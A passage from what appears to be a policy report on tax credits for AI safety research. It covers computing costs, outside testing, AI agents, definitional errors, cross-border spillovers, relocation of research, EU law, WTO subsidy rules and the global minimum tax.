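The size of a safety credit with these rules would depend heavily on whether a company rents or owns its computers. If the interpretability tool costs $4 million in wages and $6 million in computing, a developer that rents its chips would get a $2.5 million credit, and one that owns them would get $1 million. That would penalize Google, which owns much of its hardware. Past IRS instructions also said that a claimant must not be the main user of the rented computer. If officials still read the rule that way, a developer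 that leased a whole data center for itself might get no credit for the rent.

The government could instead set a standard hourly price for each type of chip and pay the credit on hours used, whoever owns the chip. A company could then inflate its claim only by misreporting hours, which auditors can check against computer records.

#### Outside testers

The 65 percent rule makes independent testing less attractive. If the company runs the $5 million weapons test with its own staff and rented chips, it gets a credit of $1.25 million. If it pays an independent organization $5 million for the same test, it gets about $810,000. Since companies have reasons to make their own tests easy, a safety credit should count independent testing in full.

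#### AI agents

The law covers wages paid "to an employee" for that employee's services (PolicyRisk, *Title 26 Internal Revenue Code*), and an AI agent is not an employee. A company can claim the cost of an agent's computing if it rents the chips, and probably the wages of people who directly supervise the research. If it buys access to another company's agents, officials would have to decide whether the fee is for renting a computer, which counts in full, or for outside research, which counts at 65 percent. As agents take over more research, this decision could affect a large share of every claim.

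AI agents could make claims easier to check. They usually work from written instructions, so a developer that kept those instructions could let an auditor read a random sample and estimate how many agents were doing safety work.

### What each mistake costs

Officials can mistakenly pay for ordinary development or refuse to fund real safety research. The table compares these two mistakes for the three claims. We assume that the developer would have trained and tested the chatbot anyway, and that the credit raises its spending on the interpretability tool from $7.5 million to $10 million, which is the response at an elasticity of 1.

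| Rule | Credit paid | Credit paid for ordinary development | Safety research refused | New research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List that includes alignment | $11.25 million | $6.75 million | $0 | $2.5 million |
| List without preference training | $3.75 million | $0 | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Purpose, judged by the company's documents | $11.25 million | $6.75 million | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Results, on a benchmark the company picks | $7.5 million | $6.75 million | $15 million | $0 |
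| Results, on a human-preference benchmark | $0 | $0 | $18 million | $0 |
| Advance approval that splits the training run | $4.5 million | $0 | $0 | $2.5 million |

The list without preference training excludes $3 million of real safety research, but it leads to as much new research as advance approval and costs $750,000 less, because the company would have done the preference training experiments anyway to protect its reputation. Denying credit for the interpretability tool is a worse mistake, because it would save $2.5 million in credit but lose $2.5 million of research.

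Officials can therefore be strict about work that makes a product more attractive, and should be more generous with work that doesn't. A strict rule on preference training would reduce research if some of the experiments depend on the subsidy. If they responded to the subsidy as strongly as the tool did, excluding them would reduce research by $750,000.

### The combination that holds up best

A short list combined with advance approval handles the three claims best. The list would exclude any training of a model that the company sells, so the panel wouldn't have to argue about the largest and most commercial claims. The panel would stop companies from stretching the remaining categories. To get a credit for its experiments on dangerous requests, the developer would have to file them as a separate project with its own staff and computing.

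The developer would get credit for the $10 million tool and for designing new weapons tests, but not for running existing ones. If the design work accounted for $2 million of the $5 million, and the company didn't file the separate experiments, it would receive $3 million. The government would pay $1.20 for each dollar of new research, compared with $4.50 under a list that includes alignment.

Reports, audits and repayment would help ensure that the company does what the panel approved. They would work only if the definition is clear, because an auditor can't show that a company broke a rule that is too vague to interpret.

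This system is close to a grant program and would lose some of a credit's simplicity. Unlike a grant program, it would fund every project that met the rules, so companies wouldn't compete for a fixed budget and could plan several years ahead. The paperwork would be heavy for a start-up with one small project, so the panel could offer it a shorter form and a fixed maximum claim.

The agency could test the definition before paying anyone. It could ask five developers for 20 finished projects each and have two panels independently classify all 100 as safety research or not. The definition would probably work if the panels agreed on 90 projects, but it would need rewriting if they agreed on 60, since tossing coins would produce agreement on about 50.

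## Cross-border benefits, location rules and trade law

Even if a government could define and check safety research perfectly, the benefits of the research it subsidizes would go largely to other countries. If an American developer publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, developers in Britain or China can use it at once.

Suppose a developer will carry out and publish a safety project if it receives a $7 million subsidy, and the results would prevent $6 million of expected harm in each of two countries. Together the countries would gain $12 million from the $7 million subsidy. Neither would pay for it alone, because it would spend $1 million more than it gained.

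Even when a country would gain from funding the project alone, it would rather the other country paid. The table shows each country's gain if the results are worth $10 million to each.

| Who pays the $7 million | Country A's gain | Country B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| A alone | $3 million | $10 million |
| B alone | $10 million | $3 million |
| Both, half each | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |

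Countries may free-ride by waiting for others to fund the research. Small countries are more tempted to do this because they keep a smaller share of the benefits from research they fund. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If benefits are proportional to output, a dollar of American subsidy has to produce about four dollars of benefits worldwide before American taxpayers break even.

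Safety research may well meet that test. Most of Jones's scenarios justify spending 1 percent of GDP, and even a quarter of that would be about $75 billion a year for the United States, far more than any government now spends. Britain has also paid for research that mostly benefits other countries, since the Alignment Project's winners came from eight countries. Governments probably spend too little because of free-riding, but they still fund some research.

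### Whether credits only move research around

Finance ministries often worry that a national credit attracts research that companies would otherwise have done elsewhere. Competition for laboratories can lead countries to subsidize too much research, while free-riding leads them to subsidize too little.

American states have competed in this way for decades. Minnesota introduced a research credit in 1982, and 32 states had one by 2006, worth on average about half as much as the federal credit. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), the economist Daniel Wilson used data on company research spending in each state from 1981 to 2004. For each state and year, he calculated the user cost of research there and the average user cost in other states, giving more weight to nearby ones. These costs differ between states only because of their credits and corporate tax rates, so he could see how research responded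 to changes in either.

In the long run, a 1 percent fall in the cost of research in a state raised research there by about 2.5 percent, and a 1 percent fall in other states' costs reduced it by about as much. Wilson concluded that nearly all of the extra research came from other states and that state credits are close to zero-sum. He got similar results when he gave more weight to states with similar industries or patents instead of nearby states.

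The claim that states gain no research overall is less certain than the claim that they take it from one another. Wilson's precise estimates come from a model that controls for national conditions with a steady trend and national output, and they are still consistent with a nationwide elasticity of up to about 0.4. When he controlled for each year separately, the margin of error was too wide to tell whether there was an overall gain.

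Wilson expected that large multinationals could also move research between countries fairly easily. Knoll, Riedel and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-border effects of R&D tax incentives*, tested this on multinational companies with sites in 26 European countries from 2000 to 2012. They measured research by counting patents, adjusted for quality, where the inventors worked. They measured cost as the amount a project must earn before tax, per dollar spent, to break even.

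When that amount fell by 10 cents at one site, the site produced about 9 percent more patents, and the same company's sites in other countries produced about 8 percent fewer. Knoll and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared sites in the same country whose sister sites abroad did or didn't face a tax change, so other events in the host country are an unlikely explanation. They also simulated the largest tax reforms of the period and found that a 10-cent cut raised the median company's total research by only 0.3 to 2.2 percent.

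The effect on a company's total depends on where it does most of its research. In an example from Knoll and colleagues, a company has 100 patents at one site and 10 at another. If research becomes 10 cents more expensive at the large site, that site loses almost 9 patents and the small one gains about 1, so the company's total falls by 7 percent. American developers appear to do most of their research at home, so an American credit would probably move less research, relative to what it added, than a credit in a country where they have a small branch office.

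The study's other findings have mixed implications for AI. Companies with large research programs relocated more, which suggests that frontier developers might too. But companies with sites far apart relocated less, which might apply to a developer with teams in San Francisco and London.

Research that moves to another country still protects people everywhere if the company publishes it, so relocation does less harm to safety than to local jobs. But it does mean that the subsidy buys less new research. The elasticity of 1 behind the earlier high estimate came from comparing research spending within countries, and some of the added spending may have moved from abroad. If half of it did, each dollar of credit would produce only 50 cents of new research worldwide, rather than $1.00.

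Credits can also help other countries, as the free-riding argument assumes. In conference slides with preliminary results, Raabe, Riedel and Voget (2023) reported that research tax incentives create knowledge spillovers across borders. They named relocation as the opposing effect.

### What location rules do to a company with several teams

Governments usually pay only for research done at home. Section 41 excludes research done outside the United States, and a safety credit that copied its terms would do the same. The 2025 tax law restored the immediate deduction for domestic research only, so companies must still deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years (Plante Moran, *OBBB restores expensing of domestic Section 174 R&E costs*, 2025).

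The table shows what $100 of safety research costs a profitable US company when its American parent pays for it. It uses the 21 percent tax rate and a 10 percent discount rate, assumes the 15 years start in the middle of the first year, and leaves out any credit from the other country.

| Where the research happens | Without a safety credit | With a 25% safety credit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $79.00 | $59.25 |
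| Abroad, credit for domestic research only | $88.80 | $88.80 |
| Abroad, credit for research anywhere | $88.80 | $66.60 |

A credit for domestic research only would triple the advantage of doing the work in the United States, from about $10 to about $30. Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on safety research in San Francisco and $40 million in London. After Congress introduces such a credit, the developer moves $10 million of the London work to San Francisco and adds $5 million of new research there. The government pays 25 percent of the $75 million now spent in San Francisco, or $18.75 million. In American data, safety research rises by $15 million, at a cost to the government of $1.25 per extra dollar. Worldwide, it rises by only $5 million, at a cost of $3.75 per extra dollar.

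The move also has drawbacks that don't appear in tax records. According to ITIF's *Patterns of US-based Firms' Foreign R&D Investments* (2025), firms do research abroad partly to reach talent in other countries. US-based firms spent $73.1 billion on foreign research in 2013 and have spent more since. A safety researcher who doesn't want to leave London may quit, perhaps for a capability team at a company that is still hiring there. The UK AI Security Institute is also in London, so a company that shrinks its team there makes everyday cooperation with government testers harder.

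Computing is much easier to move than people. A researcher in London can run an experiment on chips in Texas. The wages would not qualify for the American credit, but the company could argue that the rented computing should. If officials accepted that, companies could send all their safety experiments to American data centers without otherwise changing the research. AI agents make location rules harder to apply, because an agent's work has no location except that of its chips or the person supervising it. Rules written for laboratories would need to be clarified, and the simplest approach is probably to count computing where the chips are and wages where the employees are.

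Companies also respond to the tax system by shifting costs between parts of the group. In *Tax Avoidance as an R&D Subsidy*, Boller, Doyle and Suárez Serrato (2025) studied US multinationals that shared research costs with foreign affiliates. A ruling let these companies assign some of those costs entirely to the US parent, which increased their US deductions. They then shifted more costs, but also invested more in research. Shifting costs on paper can therefore lower the real cost of research, though a credit that depends on where people work would leave less room for such shifting than a deduction does.

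#### Why an EU country can't copy the American rule

A member of the European Union can't limit a research credit to its own territory. France did so, and its tax authorities refused the credit to the drug company Laboratoires Fournier for research it had commissioned in other member states. Fournier challenged the refusal, and in *Case C-39/04* (2005) the European Court of Justice held that the French law broke the treaty's guarantee of freedom to provide services. A laboratory in Belgium could not compete equally for French customers if only French laboratories' fees earned the credit.

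The European Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion about a French levy on drug companies in *Case C-254/97* (1999). Companies could deduct research spending from the levy only if they did the research in France. The government defended the rule as a way to keep tax checks effective, and the court rejected that defense.

A French or German safety credit would therefore have to cover research in the rest of the EU, but it could exclude research in San Francisco or, since Brexit, London. A developer with teams in Paris and Berlin would not have to choose between them. But French taxpayers would pay for safety research in Germany even if Germany had no credit and paid for none in France. A small member state has little reason to go first, which is an argument for a common EU fund or a rate that all members adopt together.

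### EU state aid rules

A member state's tax credit can break EU state aid rules even if it treats laboratories in every member state equally. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits public support, including tax breaks, that favors certain companies and affects trade within the EU, unless the European Commission or a standing exemption allows it. A research credit open to every industry generally complies because it favors no company or sector, but one limited to developers of frontier models probably wouldn't.

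The government could still offer the aid under the European Commission's block exemption, which allows research aid up to certain shares of a project's cost without individual approval. A large company can receive up to 50 percent for industrial research, which seeks new knowledge for products, and 25 percent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. Small companies and companies that publish their results widely can receive more. Aid can cover the full cost of fundamental research.

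A 25 percent safety credit would fit under these limits, but combining it with a general research credit might exceed them. For instance, if officials classified a weapons test as experimental development, the safety credit alone would use up a large company's whole allowance. Very large projects need individual approval in any case. The exemption was due to expire at the end of 2026, so a new credit would have to comply with whatever replaced it.

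Getting the classification wrong could cost the claimants more than the government. If a country pays aid without the required approval, the Commission can order it to recover up to ten years of payments, with interest. A developer that had budgeted around the credit would then have to repay it, even though it had done the research. A government should therefore get the Commission's approval before the first claim, even if its lawyers think the credit doesn't need it.

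### The WTO subsidies agreement

Outside the EU, the main limits come from the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, which took effect in 1995. Under the agreement, a tax credit can count as a subsidy because it is tax that a government chooses not to collect. Another country can act against a subsidy if it is "specific", meaning limited to certain companies or industries, and harms that country's producers.

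A general research credit is usually not specific because companies in any industry can claim it under the same written criteria. Congress could try to give a safety credit the same status by opening it to any company that does the listed research, including banks and hospitals. But specificity under the agreement also depends on who receives the money in practice. If five or ten AI developers collected nearly all of it, a foreign government could argue that the credit was still specific.

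The agreement once protected research subsidies even when they were specific. Governments could pay up to 75 percent of the cost of industrial research and up to 50 percent of the cost of development before the first commercial product, so a 25 percent safety credit would have been well within the limits. The members let this protection lapse at the end of 1999, after five years.

Losing the exemption matters less for AI than for aircraft or steel, because the agreement covers only trade in goods. An AI company that answers customers' questions over the internet sells a service, so a foreign rival would have trouble bringing a case under the agreement. Governments have never fully agreed on how to classify downloaded software.

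Makers of cars, robots and other products that contain AI are more exposed to countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs that offset subsidies. An importing country may normally impose one only if the subsidy is at least 1 percent of the product's value. If a robot maker spends $40 million on safety research, receives a $10 million credit and sells $2 billion of robots, the subsidy is 0.5 percent of sales. A safety credit would seldom reach 1 percent by itself, but officials would add it to the company's other subsidies.

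Trade rules on goods prohibit a subsidy of any size if it depends on exports or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A credit that required safety researchers to use American-made chips would break the second prohibition. A credit that required them to work in the United States would not, because it wouldn't restrict whose goods they buy.

The WTO's agreement on trade in services contains little on subsidies beyond a promise to negotiate. It requires a country to treat foreign suppliers at least as well as its own in the sectors it has opened, and a credit that excluded foreign-owned developers working in the country could breach that rule. Several members, including the EU, reserved the right to depart from it for research subsidies. WTO rulings are also hard to enforce, because the organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. The legal risk to a safety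 credit for AI services is therefore small, but a government that wants other countries to copy its credit still has reason not to discriminate against foreign-owned developers.

### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax can reduce the value of a tax credit. More than 135 countries and territories agreed to the tax in 2021, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*. A large multinational that pays less than 15 percent tax on its profits in a country owes a top-up tax that raises its rate there to 15 percent. The country where the profits are earned can collect the top-up. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect it, and failing that, other countries where the group operates can.

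A non-refundable credit lowers the tax a company counts as paid. A refundable credit counts as income instead if the government pays any unused amount within four years. Grants generally count as income too.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion in a country with a 20 percent corporate tax and receives $100 million in research credits. The table omits a separate allowance for payroll and equipment, which would reduce the top-up.

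| Credit of $100 million | Tax counted | Income counted | Effective rate | Top-up tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rules before 2026 | $100 million | $1,000 million | 10.0% | $50 million |
| Refundable | $200 million | $1,100 million | 18.2% | $0 |
| Ordinary, 2026 rules, payroll of $400 million | $122 million | $1,000 million | 12.2% | $28 million |
| Ordinary, 2026 rules, payroll of $1 billion | $155 million | $1,000 million | 15.5% | $0 |

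Under the old rules, the company would have lost half of its ordinary credit. If the country that gave the credit also collected the top-up tax, it would have taken back that half.

#### What changed in 2026

OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets out a package of changes that the countries agreed on in January 2026. For tax years starting in 2026 or later, a company can choose to add certain credits back to the tax it counts as paid, up to a cap. The cap is normally 5.5 percent of the company's payroll or of its yearly depreciation on equipment in the country, whichever is larger. In the table, a payroll of $400 million gives a cap of $22 million, and a payroll of $1 billion gives one of $55 million. A developer that owns billions of dollars of chips can use their depreciation, while one that rents its computing from a cloud provider would probably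 have to rely on payroll.

The conditions for this treatment bear directly on how a legislature could write a safety credit:

- The amount has to follow money that the company has already spent, or the volume of physical goods it has produced.
- The credit has to be open to taxpayers generally, so a country can't reserve it for groups large enough to owe the minimum tax.
- Officials can't have discretion over a critical part of the credit, though they may check in advance whether a project meets published criteria.

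Advance approval by a panel would help keep ordinary development out of a safety credit, and it could meet the last condition if the panel only applied written rules. Approval by a panel that ranked projects by scientific merit would probably not meet it. A credit for frontier developers alone might not meet the condition on openness. If the law defined frontier developers by computing power, small companies could qualify in principle, but nearly every claimant would be large enough to owe the minimum tax.

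Under the package, groups with a US parent can also elect out of the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders, according to Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package Released* (2026). Only the US tax system qualified for this treatment as of 1 January 2026, according to Grant Thornton's *Agreement on Side-by-Side Package for Global Minimum Tax*. An ordinary American safety credit would therefore keep its full value against an American developer's US profits. Congress may still want to make the credit refundable so that developers that owe no tax can benefit.

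A foreign group with a laboratory in the United States doesn't get the exemption, so its home country could still tax away part of the same credit. American groups are still subject to the minimum taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their borders. If Britain gave an ordinary credit to the London subsidiary of an American developer, Britain's domestic top-up tax could cancel some of it once the subsidiary was profitable. Other countries therefore have a stronger reason than the United States to make a safety credit refundable or use grants.

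These rules may change again during the life of a ten-year credit. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* reports that the countries plan to review the system by 2029.

### A lawful credit open to foreign research

None of these rules prevents a government from paying for safety research abroad. A credit for such research could apply the same rate to listed research wherever the company does it, and require the company to publish its results so that people in the paying country benefit. It would be refundable and open to companies in any industry, with no conditions about exports or domestic chips. An EU government would also notify the Commission and stay under the limit for each type of research.

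Auditors would need access to evidence from other countries, so the government could require claimants to keep project plans, staff records and computing logs where its auditors can read them, and refuse the credit if they don't. This would address the problem of supervision more narrowly than the ban on foreign research that the European court rejected. The government would also have to subtract any credit or grant that another country had paid for the same costs.

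Such a credit removes the reward for moving researchers, but it costs more. In the earlier example, the developer moved $10 million of work from London and added $5 million of new research, and the American government paid $18.75 million. If the credit covered both cities and the company added the same $5 million without moving anyone, the government would pay 25 percent of $105 million, or $26.25 million. That is $7.5 million more for the same amount of new research worldwide, and much of the money would go to London work the company had already planned. The open credit is the better bargain only if it leads to more research abroad than the domestic credit would have produced at home.

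Congress would probably also object to paying for jobs in London. An agreement between governments could avoid this. If the United States, Britain and the EU's members all subsidized safety research at the same rate, each could pay only for work within its own borders (though EU members would still have to cover one another's laboratories), and a company would gain little by moving. The agreement would also divide the cost among the countries, as in the last row of the first table. They would have to agree on both the rate and what counts as safety research, because a country with a looser definition would in effect offer a higher rate.

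A smaller group of countries could start with a shared grant fund, which wouldn't require any of them to change their tax law. The fund could choose proposals regardless of where the researchers live. This suits academic and non-profit research better than research inside AI developers, since governments reluctant to fund their own AI companies will be even more reluctant to fund foreign ones.
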